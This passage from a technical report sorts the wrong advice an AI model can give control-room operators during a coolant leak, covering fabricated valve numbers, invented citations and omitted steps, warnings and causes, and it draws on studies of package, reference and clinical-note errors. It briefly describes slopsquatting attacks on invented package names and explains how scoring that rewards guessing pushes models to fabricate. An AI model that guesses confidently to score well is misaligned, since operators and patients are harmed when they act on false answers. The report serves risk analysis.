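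- Asked whether the system raises or lowers the pressure, it answered correctly that the pressure falls, but expanded "MSLB", the abbreviation for main steam line break, as "Minor Stationary Leak".
- Asked what MSLB means, it replied that it did not know and that the retrieved text did not explain the term. The safety report does contain it, on a page that the search had missed.

According to the paper's section on the failures, these answers came from Microsoft's Phi-3-small, the same model that gave the correct one, although the researchers also used OpenAI's GPT-4o. They deliberately reworded questions to bring out different failures, so the five cases show what can happen but not how often. In the conference slides *Use of AI for Interpreting Technical Specifications for Power Uprates* (Mapes, 2025), an expert reviewer judged one answer to have a wrong value, three to be right on the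 point asked, and one to be a refusal.

Under the decision rule, 55 psig is a misapplied procedure and "Minor Stationary Leak" is a fabrication. The refusal gets no label, and neither does the answer from training knowledge, because the reviewer found nothing false in it. The label for the table citation depends on the retrieved passage, which puts the accident's peak pressure below the design pressure of 54 psig, "as shown in table 6.2-6". If this means that the table lists the peak pressure, the model misread the passage and the citation is a fabrication. If the passage points to the wrong table, the assistant repeated a fault in a current plant document, which none of the five kinds covers. The analyst should treat such a fault as an error in the document, since it could mislead an operator who never used the assistant.

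*The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, a follow-up report by Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (September 2025), also tested newer models. The best reached 100% on some questions but gave wrong answers when the wording changed slightly. They typically took 8 minutes per question, which would use up most of the ten minutes available for the leak.

### The hard case of 55 psig

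The answer of 55 psig is about 2% too high. It looks like a design pressure, and the error is in the unsafe direction because it overstates the pressure the containment was designed to withstand. The model copied its source accurately, but the search had returned a document that did not apply to the plant, so someone repairing the assistant would need to fix the search.

In the decision rule, the check for a document comes before the check of how close the value is, because the document affects what the operator can find out. Here the linked passage agrees with the answer, so to find the error the operator has to open the plant's safety report or notice that the generic document prints the figure in square brackets. The brackets, which the assistant left out of its answer, probably mark values that each plant must replace with its own.

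The label "misapplied procedure" is therefore more informative about the checks that remain than "wrong number" would be. But an analyst cannot assign it from the screen alone, and an operator reading the answer has no more reason to doubt this 55 than a 55 that the model had made up.

### Sorting by cause

Developers of retrieval systems sort errors by cause, usually by the earliest part of the system that went wrong. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, list 16 types under four stages: cutting documents into passages, retrieving passages, reranking them with a second model, and generating the answer. They ran a system on 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine, and their automatic grader marked 832 answers wrong. Most errors from the cutting stage came from passages that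 had lost their context, so the researchers cut the documents at sentence boundaries. They also gave the model more passages. After both changes, wrong answers fell to 534.

*Doctor-RAG* (2026) also labels each failure by the earliest component that spoiled the answer, and repairs only that component. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied 22 unnoticed failures in a personal assistant that ran scheduled jobs. Wu first sorted them by the job or file that failed, but gave this up because the same mechanism kept turning up in unrelated jobs. A defence against one mechanism protected all of those jobs, while the location labels predicted nothing.

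Good evidence supports sorting wrong answers by cause when the goal is repair. A risk analyst has different needs, because the same cause can leave operators in very different positions. When Leung's system failed to retrieve the right passage, the model might give an incomplete answer, invent something to fill the gap, or decline. The Idaho reports show something similar. In the July example, the search retrieved the wrong document and the answer was 55 psig. In September, the question named the Farley plant, the search again retrieved the wrong document, and the answer was "I don't know". An operator would have had a false pressure in the first case and would have known to look elsewhere in the second.

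The cause assigned to a wrong answer can also change. In July, Mapes and colleagues described the mistaken table citation as the model misinterpreting the document. By September, although neither the answer nor the retrieved passage had changed, they attributed it to an error in the document, which the model should have checked. They also no longer counted refusal as a separate type.

Repairs can also change the mix of errors. In Leung's figures, errors from the first three stages fell from 560 to 246 after the improvements, while those from the generation stage rose from 272 to 288. The number of answers labelled "fabricated content" rose from 34 to 53. The automatic labels are too unreliable to give that rise much weight, but a system can make fewer errors overall without making fewer of every kind.

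### Sorting by the chances left to recover

A reliability analyst could instead group answers by the chances they leave the operator to recover, since the risk model counts only errors that nobody corrects in time. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, similarly criticize existing classifications for comparing the text with a reference and ignoring its reader. Such classifications give the same label to a cautious error that the reader notices and a confident one that the reader acts on. Wu's incidents also show how much can depend on the reader. About 70% came to light because the system's developer noticed something in the output, while the automatic tests found almost none. But the developer knew far better than most users what the output should look like.

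Grouping by recovery has two serious drawbacks. First, the chance to recover depends on the plant, the screen, the crew and the minutes available as well as on the answer. The advice to close V-241 would belong in one group at a plant with an interlock on that valve and in another at a plant without one. Second, the definitions would settle in advance what the analyst is trying to find out. If "slightly wrong number" meant an error that operators cannot catch by reading, no experiment could show that they sometimes do.

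The five kinds avoid both problems by using standards that an analyst can check against documents and the operator's account. The analyst can then record the cause separately for whoever maintains the assistant, and estimate recovery for each plant. The separation is imperfect because "close enough to look right" includes a judgement about the reader. Step 3 should therefore depend on what a competent operator would probably accept, rather than on whether the operator in a particular event did.

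### Other classifications

Research on language models often divides errors into those of factuality and those of faithfulness. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines a factual error as a false claim about the world, whatever the source contains, and an unfaithful one as a departure from the source, whether or not the result is true. In the leak example, an invented valve and an altered pressure fail both tests if the retrieved passage is correct. A limit copied from a withdrawn edition is faithful but false. Answers that omit content or misread the question can pass both tests, since every statement in them may be true and supported by a passage. A plant that screened only for factuality and faithfulness could miss these errors.

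The faithfulness test can also reject a correct answer. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a source dates Google's founding to 2001 and a model answers 1998, which is true but unfaithful. The same happens in the plant if a search retrieves the withdrawn limit of 125 bar and the model answers 140, the correct limit. *The Map of Misbelief* objects that the division confuses where an error came from with the test applied to it.

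The common terms intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination also vary in meaning. In one usage, a checker can detect an intrinsic error from the model's input and output alone but needs outside information to detect an extrinsic one. *The Map of Misbelief* instead calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the input and extrinsic if it reveals a gap in the model's knowledge. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such overlapping schemes make results harder to compare, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the definition determines what a benchmark measures. An analyst who finds a published hallucination rate should therefore check how the source defines hallucination before using the rate for any of the five kinds.

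Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, classify errors in the written reasoning that some models produce before an answer. They separate errors in reading the question from errors in carrying out the reasoning, such as faulty calculations, and from failures to manage the process, such as endless loops. Separating reading errors from calculation errors is useful to an operator, because rechecking the arithmetic will reveal a faulty calculation but not a misread question. One type of reading error is a missing constraint, where the model ignores a condition in the question. If the operator asks about closing V-214 with the pump running and the model ignores the pump, the answer may be correct for a simpler question. The decision rule then labels it a misread question, although a developer might see an omission. Wang's scheme has no category for answers based on a superseded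 document, and using it requires access to the model's reasoning.

For regulated software, mainly in clinical research, Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes six risk categories:

- factual errors and omissions
- harmful or out-of-scope advice
- privacy and security
- bias
- instability after updates
- adversarial misuse

The list is broader than the five kinds because it covers what a company must test before release. It is also less detailed than a control room needs, since a false pressure value and a missing pump instruction fall in the same category. Zhou gives a workable standard for omissions, which is whether a competent expert would consider the missing fact necessary for the task. Out-of-scope advice has no counterpart among the five kinds because it can be entirely correct. For example, a document search tool may give the crew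 correct instructions for isolating a leak without being approved for that job.

Leung's 16 types come closest to the five kinds. They include fabricated content, incomplete answers, numerical errors and factual answers that do not address the question. They have no type for a superseded document, partly because the study excluded faults in the document collection. They also include a type that the five kinds lack, misinterpretation, in which the model receives the right passages but misrepresents them. It was the most common generation error in the first run, with 178 cases against 34 of fabricated content. In the leak, a model might turn "the crew must close V-214" into "V-214 closes automatically". The decision rule puts this under fabrication, since nothing in the plant closes that valve by itself. But the operator can look up the passage that contradicts a misinterpretation, whereas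 a wholly invented instruction may have no source to look up. Analysts who find many misinterpretations should count them separately within fabrication.

### Answers with several errors, and refusals

Leung and Zhou both allow an error to belong to more than one category, but the decision rule gives each wrong or missing item one label, so an answer gets as many labels as it has such items. "Close V-214 at 125 bar" contains two errors, which can lead to different human failure events: a leak that the crew isolates too late, and the loss of the purification pump. The analyst should attach each label to the event that the error could cause, rather than label the whole answer by its most striking error.

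Errors in the same answer are not independent, because noticing one can lead the operator to catch another. If an answer names a valve that does not exist and also gives a false pressure, an operator who notices the first error may distrust everything else on the screen and open the procedure, which gives the correct pressure. If the rest of the answer agrees with what the operator knows, the same false pressure may go unchecked.

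A plain refusal contains nothing false, and the operator can see that the answer is missing. It is closer to the missing advice in the 2015 process-control experiment, which did less harm than wrong advice, although the operator still loses the time spent asking. Two replies that resemble a refusal are harder to classify. If the assistant names the valve but says it could not find the pressure limit, the label "omitted content" does not apply, because the assistant has disclosed the gap. If it says the procedure sets no limit, it has made a false claim about the plant's documents. Leung gives a similar example, in which a model that received no information about a company's fundraising in a given month answered that the company had raised no money.

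### Agreement between raters

Nobody has tested whether two analysts would sort the same answer into the same one of the five kinds. Studies of other classifications suggest that agreement depends heavily on how fine the labels are. When people checked answers that Leung's automatic grader had marked wrong, they agreed that 92.9% were wrong. The automatic labels matched the human ones on the stage that caused the error in 57.8% of cases, and on the exact type of error in 40.3%. These figures compare a machine with people, so they do not show how often two people would agree.

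Some agreement arises by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. Leung's stage labels for 377 errors give p_o = 0.578 and p_e = 0.283, so κ is about 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Raters reached a much higher κ, 0.88, on a classification Wu cites of failures in systems of several cooperating language models, which has 14 types and more than 1,600 annotated records. Wu's own classification had no independent raters.

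A high kappa would show that people can apply the definitions consistently, but not that the definitions divide the errors in the right places. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, distinguish the labels researchers choose from the underlying ways a model fails, which nobody observes directly, and from the available fixes. They note that one fix often works for errors under several labels. For example, giving a model a program that does arithmetic can reduce errors in calculation, unit conversion and dates.

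Before the five kinds are used in a risk model, two analysts could sort the same answers independently and calculate kappa for each kind. They would probably disagree most often about what an answer needed to include, and about cases like V-241, where the label depends on what the operator meant by two words typed while alarms were sounding.

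## Fabricated content

Fabrications, which correspond to nothing in the plant or its documents, can meet very different obstacles once an operator tries to use them. In the leak, where the crew should stop the pump and then close V-214 at 140 bar, a model could invent something in three ways:

- Non-existent item: the answer is "Close V-219", and the plant has no valve with that number.
- Coincidental match: the answer is "Close V-224". The model made the number up, but the plant happens to have a V-224, which supplies cooling water to a pump in another system. No document connects it with isolating a leak.
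- Invented support: the answer is "Stop the pump and close V-214 at 140 bar, as section 4.7 requires". The instruction is right, but the procedure has no section 4.7.

V-224 is a fabrication rather than a small numerical error, even though it is only one digit off. A limit of 139 bar is almost as good as 140, but a valve number identifies a particular valve, so closing V-224 would help with the leaking pipe no more than closing V-914.

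### An item that does not exist

An operator reading "Close V-219" may see nothing odd, because a plant has many valves and the number has the usual form. Checking the source would expose the error, since the procedure lists V-214, not V-219. If the operator skips that check, the attempt to close V-219 fails, because no switch on the panel has that number and a colleague sent to the pipe finds no such label. A supervisor asked where V-219 is can say at once that it doesn't exist. The plant's response doesn't reveal the error, because nobody has changed anything.

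The harm is mostly lost time, but an operator who can't find V-219 may assume a typing error and choose the valve with the closest existing number, which could be the wrong one.

Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that when a model makes up a function or a library, the programmer finds out as soon as the code runs, because the computer reports an error. Prose has no such automatic check. Willison worries more about code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. The argument fits V-219 well, except that a programmer can quickly correct the code and run it again, while the operator is searching for a valve as coolant escapes.

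Good counts of invented names also exist for software. Programmers download packages of ready-made code by name from public registries. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) used 16 models to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and compared the recommended packages with the registries' lists. Of the 2.23 million packages recommended, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

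In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. For each model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages it mentioned did not exist. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five that anyone can download and run, had a rate of 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had closed at this level. But the best of the five did no better than the best model of 2024, which had a rate of 3.59%.

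These rates don't transfer to valve numbers, which appear far less often than popular packages in the text that models learn from. The rates also depend on how a study decides whether a package exists. Churilov's earlier versions gave rates about a quarter higher, mainly because they counted correct import statements as invented packages when the name used in the code differed from the name in the registry. A plant that audits its assistant could make the same mistake with valves that the staff know by a local name.

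An operator who doubts that a valve named by the assistant exists might ask again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. A changed answer is therefore a good reason for suspicion, but a repeated answer is weak evidence that the valve exists.

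Asking a different model helps more, though the two answers are not independent. In the 2024 study, 81% of the invented names came from only one model. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct inventions, but they account for about 42% of the times any model mentioned an invented package. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials, which refer to packages by informal names. Similarly, two assistants that learned from the same sloppy manuals could both name the same wrong valve.

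### An invented item that matches a real one

Nothing stops an operator from following the advice "Close V-224", because the valve exists, the switch works, and the indicator shows the valve closing. The operator has little reason to question the answer, and the number may even look familiar. Checking the source catches the error as well as it does for V-219, because the procedure names V-214. A supervisor who knows the purification system may object, but one who only confirms that V-224 exists will not catch the error.

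If those checks fail, only the plant's response can reveal the error. The pressure keeps falling, and eventually a pump in another system starts to overheat. The operator can see both signs but has to connect them with the valve, and the temperature alarm draws attention to a different part of the plant. The crew now has an uncontrolled leak and may also lose that pump, which could be a separate human failure event.

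Invented instructions about real equipment go unnoticed just as easily. If the answer adds "wait three minutes for the pump to cool before closing V-214", the pump and valve both exist, and the operator can carry out the step without noticing that it was invented.

How often an invented number matches a real valve depends partly on how many of the possible numbers the plant uses. If a plant uses 400 of the numbers from V-001 to V-999, a number chosen at random would match a real valve about 40% of the time. Models don't choose at random, and software studies give mixed evidence on how close invented names are to real ones. Spracklen and colleagues found that only 13.4% of invented Python package names were within two characters of a real one, but 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages. The plant equivalent would be a valve number that exists only in a neighbouring unit. Of the 104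 names that every model in Churilov's study invented, 54 were one character away from a real package name.

In software, an attacker can create the match deliberately by registering a harmful package under a name that models tend to invent, which is called slopsquatting. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, at least one of them with malicious code. Spracklen and colleagues note that, before that study, a researcher had published a package under an invented name and found that people downloaded it and built it into other software. Evidently, some users do not notice that a name was invented when the installation succeeds. Nobody can add a valve to a plant this way, so a match there would happen by chance.

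A designer could have software look up every valve number in the plant's equipment register before the operator sees the answer. This would remove V-219 but not V-224. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a detector for package names that starts with such a lookup and then applies a statistical classifier to the name and its registry record. Half of the names it flagged were already in the registry, as poor imitations of well-known projects, and only the classifier caught them.

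Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers contain an invented valve number, and 80 of those match a real valve. The lookup removes the other 120, so the fabrication rate falls by 60%, but 80 answers could still send an operator to the wrong valve. Operators would also see fewer obvious mistakes, and the alarm experiments suggest that people check less when errors are rare. A better lookup would also check whether the valve belongs to the system in question, which would rule out V-224.

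Giving models retrieved information reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that it cut the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%, averaged over eight models, some of them very small.

### Invented reasons and citations

An operator who follows "Stop the pump and close V-214 at 140 bar, as section 4.7 requires" does the right thing even if section 4.7 doesn't exist. The pressure steadies, and a supervisor who knows the procedure agrees. The invented citation affects only the check of the source. An operator who looks for the section loses time and may reject a correct instruction because they can't find it. One who doesn't look may take the precise reference as a sign that no check is needed. That does no harm here, but if the advice named the wrong valve, V-224,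 the same citation would discourage the check most likely to reveal the error. Idaho's "Minor Stationary Leak" was also a false detail in an otherwise correct answer.

An invented reason can do harm even when the advice is correct. If the answer is to close V-214 "because the relief valve on that pipe is out of service", the operator isolates the leak but may later make another decision based on the false belief that the relief valve doesn't work.

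Academic references are the best-studied kind of invented citation, and fabrication rates vary widely. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early test of 636 references in short literature reviews written by two models. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%, often by joining real authors to invented titles. In a separate test on economics, reliability fell as the questions became more specialized, which is discouraging for questions about a single plant. Newer models still fabricate references. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a 2026 benchmark of 13 models with rates between 14% and 95%.

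According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), an early test of ChatGPT on a medical topic produced five references, none with a real title. Their identification numbers in PubMed, the main index of medical literature, led to real but unrelated papers, so checking only that a number worked would not have exposed the fabrication.

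*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to see how many invented references survive human checking. The researchers searched for each cited title and measured how much the share of untraceable titles had risen since language models came into wide use. By August 2025 it had risen by 0.27 percentage points in PubMed Central, a collection of mostly biomedical journal articles, and by 1.91 points in a collection of social science and law manuscripts. Across four collections, they estimate about 147,000 invented references in 2025. These rates are much lower than those in the model tests, but most references in the papers probably did not come from a model, so the difference does not show how many errors people caught.

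Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in papers submitted to the preprint site arXiv got past moderators. Among biology preprints later published in journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Peer reviewers at a machine learning conference also failed to flag invented citations in 50 submissions, according to *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026). The paper also mentions a legal brief that cited nonexistent court cases, but a rate can't be estimated from that incident.

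Moderators and reviewers mostly read for other things, so these figures show what happens when a reviewer could check a detail but has no reason to. A shift supervisor who glances at an answer and finds it sensible is in a similar position, but one whose job is to look up the valve number should do far better.

### Why models fabricate

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain fabrication as the product of two stages of training. In the first, called pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. The researchers compare producing true statements with the task of telling true statements from plausible false ones, and prove that

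err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is how often the model's probabilities would misclassify a statement drawn from an even mix of true and false ones. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text, and it should be small after pretraining. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large because its output would not resemble the training text.

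The lower bound on the error rate is highest for facts without a pattern. A birthday has 364 wrong alternatives, and nothing else about the person helps to rule them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Valve numbers are similar. A model can learn their format, but nothing about a purification pipe implies that its valve is number 214, so an invented number will tend to look right.

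In the second stage, developers adjust the model to be more useful and accurate, and judge it with standard tests. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns none, a guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, so the same guess has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 9 = −7. The argument later appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

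Retrieval alone does not remove the incentive to guess, which remains when a search finds nothing useful. An instruction to admit ignorance may not be enough either. When researchers asked a model for Kalai's birthday "if you know", it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A plant could penalize wrong answers when it compares assistants before buying one.

The proof concerns pretraining, so we can't tell from it how much of a finished assistant's fabrication is due to test scores. Müller and colleagues list two other explanations. The first is a mathematical proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI, which employs most of the researchers behind the guessing argument, maintains in *Why language models hallucinate* that fabrication is still avoidable because a model can decline to answer. The second is that developers train models on human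 ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. If so, an operator who asks "it's V-224, isn't it?" is more likely to get a wrong confirmation than one who asks which valve to close.

### Is fabrication the most dangerous kind?

Fabrication is arguably the most serious kind of wrong advice because no document limits what a model can invent. The model could recommend almost any action, including one for which no designer has provided an interlock. Fabricated advice also sounds as confident as correct advice. *The AI Danger In the Making*, from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, includes made-up facts among the reasons to keep AI out of critical uses, such as power systems, until developers have tested it and added safeguards. It does not compare made-up facts with other kinds of wrong answer.

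All five kinds of wrong advice come in confident prose, so confidence is not a reason to rank fabrication first. The lack of a source document helps an operator who checks to catch a fabrication. A limit copied from a withdrawn edition matches the passage linked to the answer, whereas the current and withdrawn procedures would both contradict the advice about V-224. The point about interlocks is sound, but it applies only to invented instructions that someone can carry out.

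The opposite claim, that fabrications are the easiest errors to catch, holds for V-219 because the operator cannot complete the action. It is less convincing when someone has to choose to check. Zhao and colleagues consider invented references among the easiest fabrications to detect, since a cited paper either exists or doesn't, yet most of them went undetected. An operator could also catch V-224 easily by checking the procedure, but may not do so under time pressure.

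A single fabrication rate for an assistant doesn't separate invented instructions that an operator could carry out from those that are impossible. Before using such a rate, an analyst should take a sample of the invented instructions and count how many could be carried out, because an operator who tries to follow one of these won't be stopped by finding it impossible.

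## Omitted content

An operator who receives an invented instruction at least has something to look up or try out. When an assistant leaves something out, the operator sees only the rest of the answer, and the rest may be entirely correct. In the leak, where the crew should stop the pump and then close V-214 at 140 bar, an answer could lack any of four things:

- A step: the answer is "Close V-214 at 140 bar". The operator closes the valve with the purification pump running and wrecks the pump.
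- A condition: the answer is "Search for the leak, then stop the pump and close V-214". It doesn't mention that the search must end at 140 bar, so the crew may still be searching at 130.
- A warning: the answer is "Stop the pump and close V-214 at 140 bar". Both actions are there in the right order, but nothing tells the operator that closing the valve with the pump running would wreck the pump.
- A possible cause: earlier in the event, the operator asks why the pressure is falling. The assistant suggests a relief valve stuck open, a leak inside the containment and a faulty gauge, but not the purification pipe. The crew checks three things that are in order while coolant escapes outside the containment.

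Omitting the cause does harm earliest, while the crew is still trying to work out why the pressure is falling. The crew won't ask which valve closes the purification pipe until someone thinks of that pipe.

### When an absence is an error

Every answer leaves out almost everything known about the plant, so an omission is an error only if the answer must be complete for a particular task. The operator asked for a valve and a pressure, and "Close V-214 at 140 bar" answers that question fully but is incomplete guidance for isolating the pipe. A risk analyst should judge the answer against the task, because the omission breaks the pump however the operator worded the question.

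Where no procedure sets the standard, as with many diagnoses, experts must list what a complete answer needs. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, did this for 100 medical consultations based on real electronic requests from doctors to specialists. Eight language models proposed 17,278 tests, drugs, referrals and other actions, which the researchers merged into 4,249. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. An action with a score of 7 or more belongs in a complete answer. On appropriate and inappropriate actions, the three ratings were within two points of one another 95.5% of the time, so experts can agree on what an answer needs when they have a list in front of them. But the list could be missing actions that none of the eight models proposed.

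Language models can disagree about how important a detail is when they have no written criteria. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two models grade the importance of the same clinical details, and the two agreed barely more often than chance (κ = 0.18). Two models with a written rubric reached κ = 0.66, but they were a different pair grading a different set of details.

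A standard for omissions can also be too strict. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested software that flags errors in medical summaries, using GPT-5 to label the errors. In one set of hospital records, about ten times as long as their summaries, GPT-5 labelled 61% of the source sentences as important but missing. A summary one tenth as long could hardly have covered them all. For notes of conversations, where the source was less than twice as long as the notes, the figure was 11%. An omission rate therefore depends on the standard and on how much the assistant had to shorten its source. An operator who wants two lines from a long procedure should expect gaps.

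### Counts from medicine

The most detailed counts of omitted content come from medical notes, so a control-room analyst has to use counts from another field. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different instructions and workflows, each on 25 transcripts, producing 450 notes.

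Fifty doctors checked the notes, with two doctors assigned to each note. They checked every sentence of the note against the transcript and labelled unsupported sentences as hallucinations. They then checked every clinically relevant sentence of the transcript against the note and labelled missing ones as omissions. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

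| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

There were about nine omissions for every hallucination. The percentage for omissions was only about twice as high because the two percentages have different denominators. Asgari and colleagues emphasize that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, and conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That is true of a single error, but omissions were so much more numerous that the average note had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. An analyst who wants to know how often an answer will mislead someone needs the comparison per note.

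In one series of experiments by Asgari and colleagues, changes to the prompt cut major omissions from 61 to none. Finding none in 25 notes is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 11% of notes. The team also compared its prompts on the same transcripts, so the final prompt may suit those transcripts especially well. Most of the team worked at Tortus AI, and the first prompts came from their own product. Major omissions rose from 24 to 47 when the model had to list the facts in the transcript before writing the note, although this had seemed a plausible remedy.

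Other counts vary widely, but omissions outnumber hallucinations in most of them. *OmitEHR* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations in 147 chart summaries, and another in which 47% of GPT-4's emergency department summaries contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists a 2026 evaluation in which 25 of 100 summaries by a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, contained omissions and 2 contained hallucinations. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that software most often left out psychosocial context, normal findings and symptoms that patients reported, even when its notes were otherwise detailed.

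A note records what someone has already said, but the operator in the leak wants advice, which the NOHARM benchmark tested. Wu and colleagues ran 20 language models and four medical assistants with document retrieval on the benchmark's cases and compared each answer with physicians' ratings. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omitted content accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The assistants with retrieval had the lowest error rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following the advice of any system.

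*IatroBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, scored the harm from what answers left out separately from the harm from what they recommended. The harm from omissions was larger on average for all six models.

The scoring may explain part of NOHARM's 80%. Its automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many of the missing actions concerned counselling and follow-up. Wu and colleagues add that it may be fairer to blame a doctor who treats such an answer as a full consultation than to blame the model.

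These results are probably a better guide to missing causes than to missing steps, because a question about why the pressure is falling is as open-ended as a medical consultation. A plant can prevent most missing steps by having the assistant display the relevant section of the procedure in full instead of summarizing it.

### Why readers miss what is not there

Omitted content is hard to notice because it gives the operator no statement to compare with what they know, whereas a false valve number can conflict with their knowledge of the pipe. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) notes that an omitted fact "leaves no output span to verify". If the advice leaves out a pump step, the operator has to think of the pump without any prompt from the text. Wu and colleagues observe that a trusted answer looks the same whether or not it is complete.

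Reading the answer closely can help reveal an omission if another part of the answer refers to the missing item. For example, an attentive operator who reads "Close V-214 at 140 bar, and restart the pump after the repair" should wonder when the pump stopped.

Language models also have difficulty with omissions when they check text. Fox and colleagues built pairs of clinical notes, one correct and the other with a single fact missing, added or altered, and had models score each note against the transcript. They tested eight checker designs and counted how often each scored the flawed note below the correct one, where guessing would give 50%. The checkers did so for 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered facts, but for only 50% to 63% of pairs with missing facts. Rewording the instructions and combining several votes did not produce a usable detector.

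Detection improved only when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. If an operator asks a second assistant whether anything is missing, a "no" is therefore weak evidence that the advice is complete. Software that already has a list of a procedure's steps could probably do better, since it would not have to work out what to look for.

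Whether people find omissions harder to catch than false statements is less clear. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. The medical reference service epocrates reports that, for each error, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with it adequately. Fox and colleagues note that these physicians caught omissions about as often as errors of fact, and suggest that difficulty noticing omissions may be specific to machines.

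Four planted errors are too few to settle the question. The physicians could also compare the draft with the patient's message beside it. Only a quarter to a third of them dealt properly with any given error, so the equal rates mean that they were poor at catching both kinds.

Bedi and colleagues measured this more directly in a preliminary study of 75 reviews by clinicians. Clinicians with the source text found 50.4% of the omissions unaided. When software highlighted source sentences that the summary had probably left out, they found 60.3% themselves, and omissions that only the software caught brought the total to 79.0%. The reviews took no longer with the software. An operator would probably find less than 50%, because the operator may not have the source open and is trying to stop a leak rather than review a text.

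### What can still reveal the gap

An incomplete answer rarely shows that it is incomplete, so recovery depends on something outside the answer, such as an independent list, the operator's memory of the task, or feedback from the plant.

The procedure, the operator's training, or an interlock can reveal the missing pump step. An operator who follows the procedure will reach a step that the answer lacks. One who has isolated this pipe in training may reach for the pump switch out of habit. If the plant has an interlock that keeps V-214 open while the pump runs, the valve will not close, which points to the missing step. Without any of these, the plant's response comes too late to save the pump. It is also misleading at first, because closing V-214 stops the leak and the pressure steadies, as the operator hoped.

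A missing warning is harder to find than a missing step because the answer still includes every action. An operator who compares the answer with the procedure's numbered steps finds both steps in the right order and may skip the note between them. Following the answer also works if nothing else goes wrong. The warning matters if the pump keeps running after the operator turns its switch. With the pressure at 140 bar, the answer's next instruction is to close the valve, and an operator who doesn't know the danger may close it.

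Harm from a missing warning thus requires a second failure, so most omissions will have no consequence and nobody will report them. A long record of trouble-free answers is therefore weak evidence that an assistant includes the warnings it should. An interlock would protect the pump here as well. But a procedure writer has less need to warn about an action that an interlock already prevents, so the warnings in a procedure may mostly concern dangers that nothing else blocks.

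The missing condition gives the operator nothing to attempt. The gauge reads 138 bar and the ten minutes have already started, but only someone who remembers the limit or has the procedure open knows that the search should have ended.

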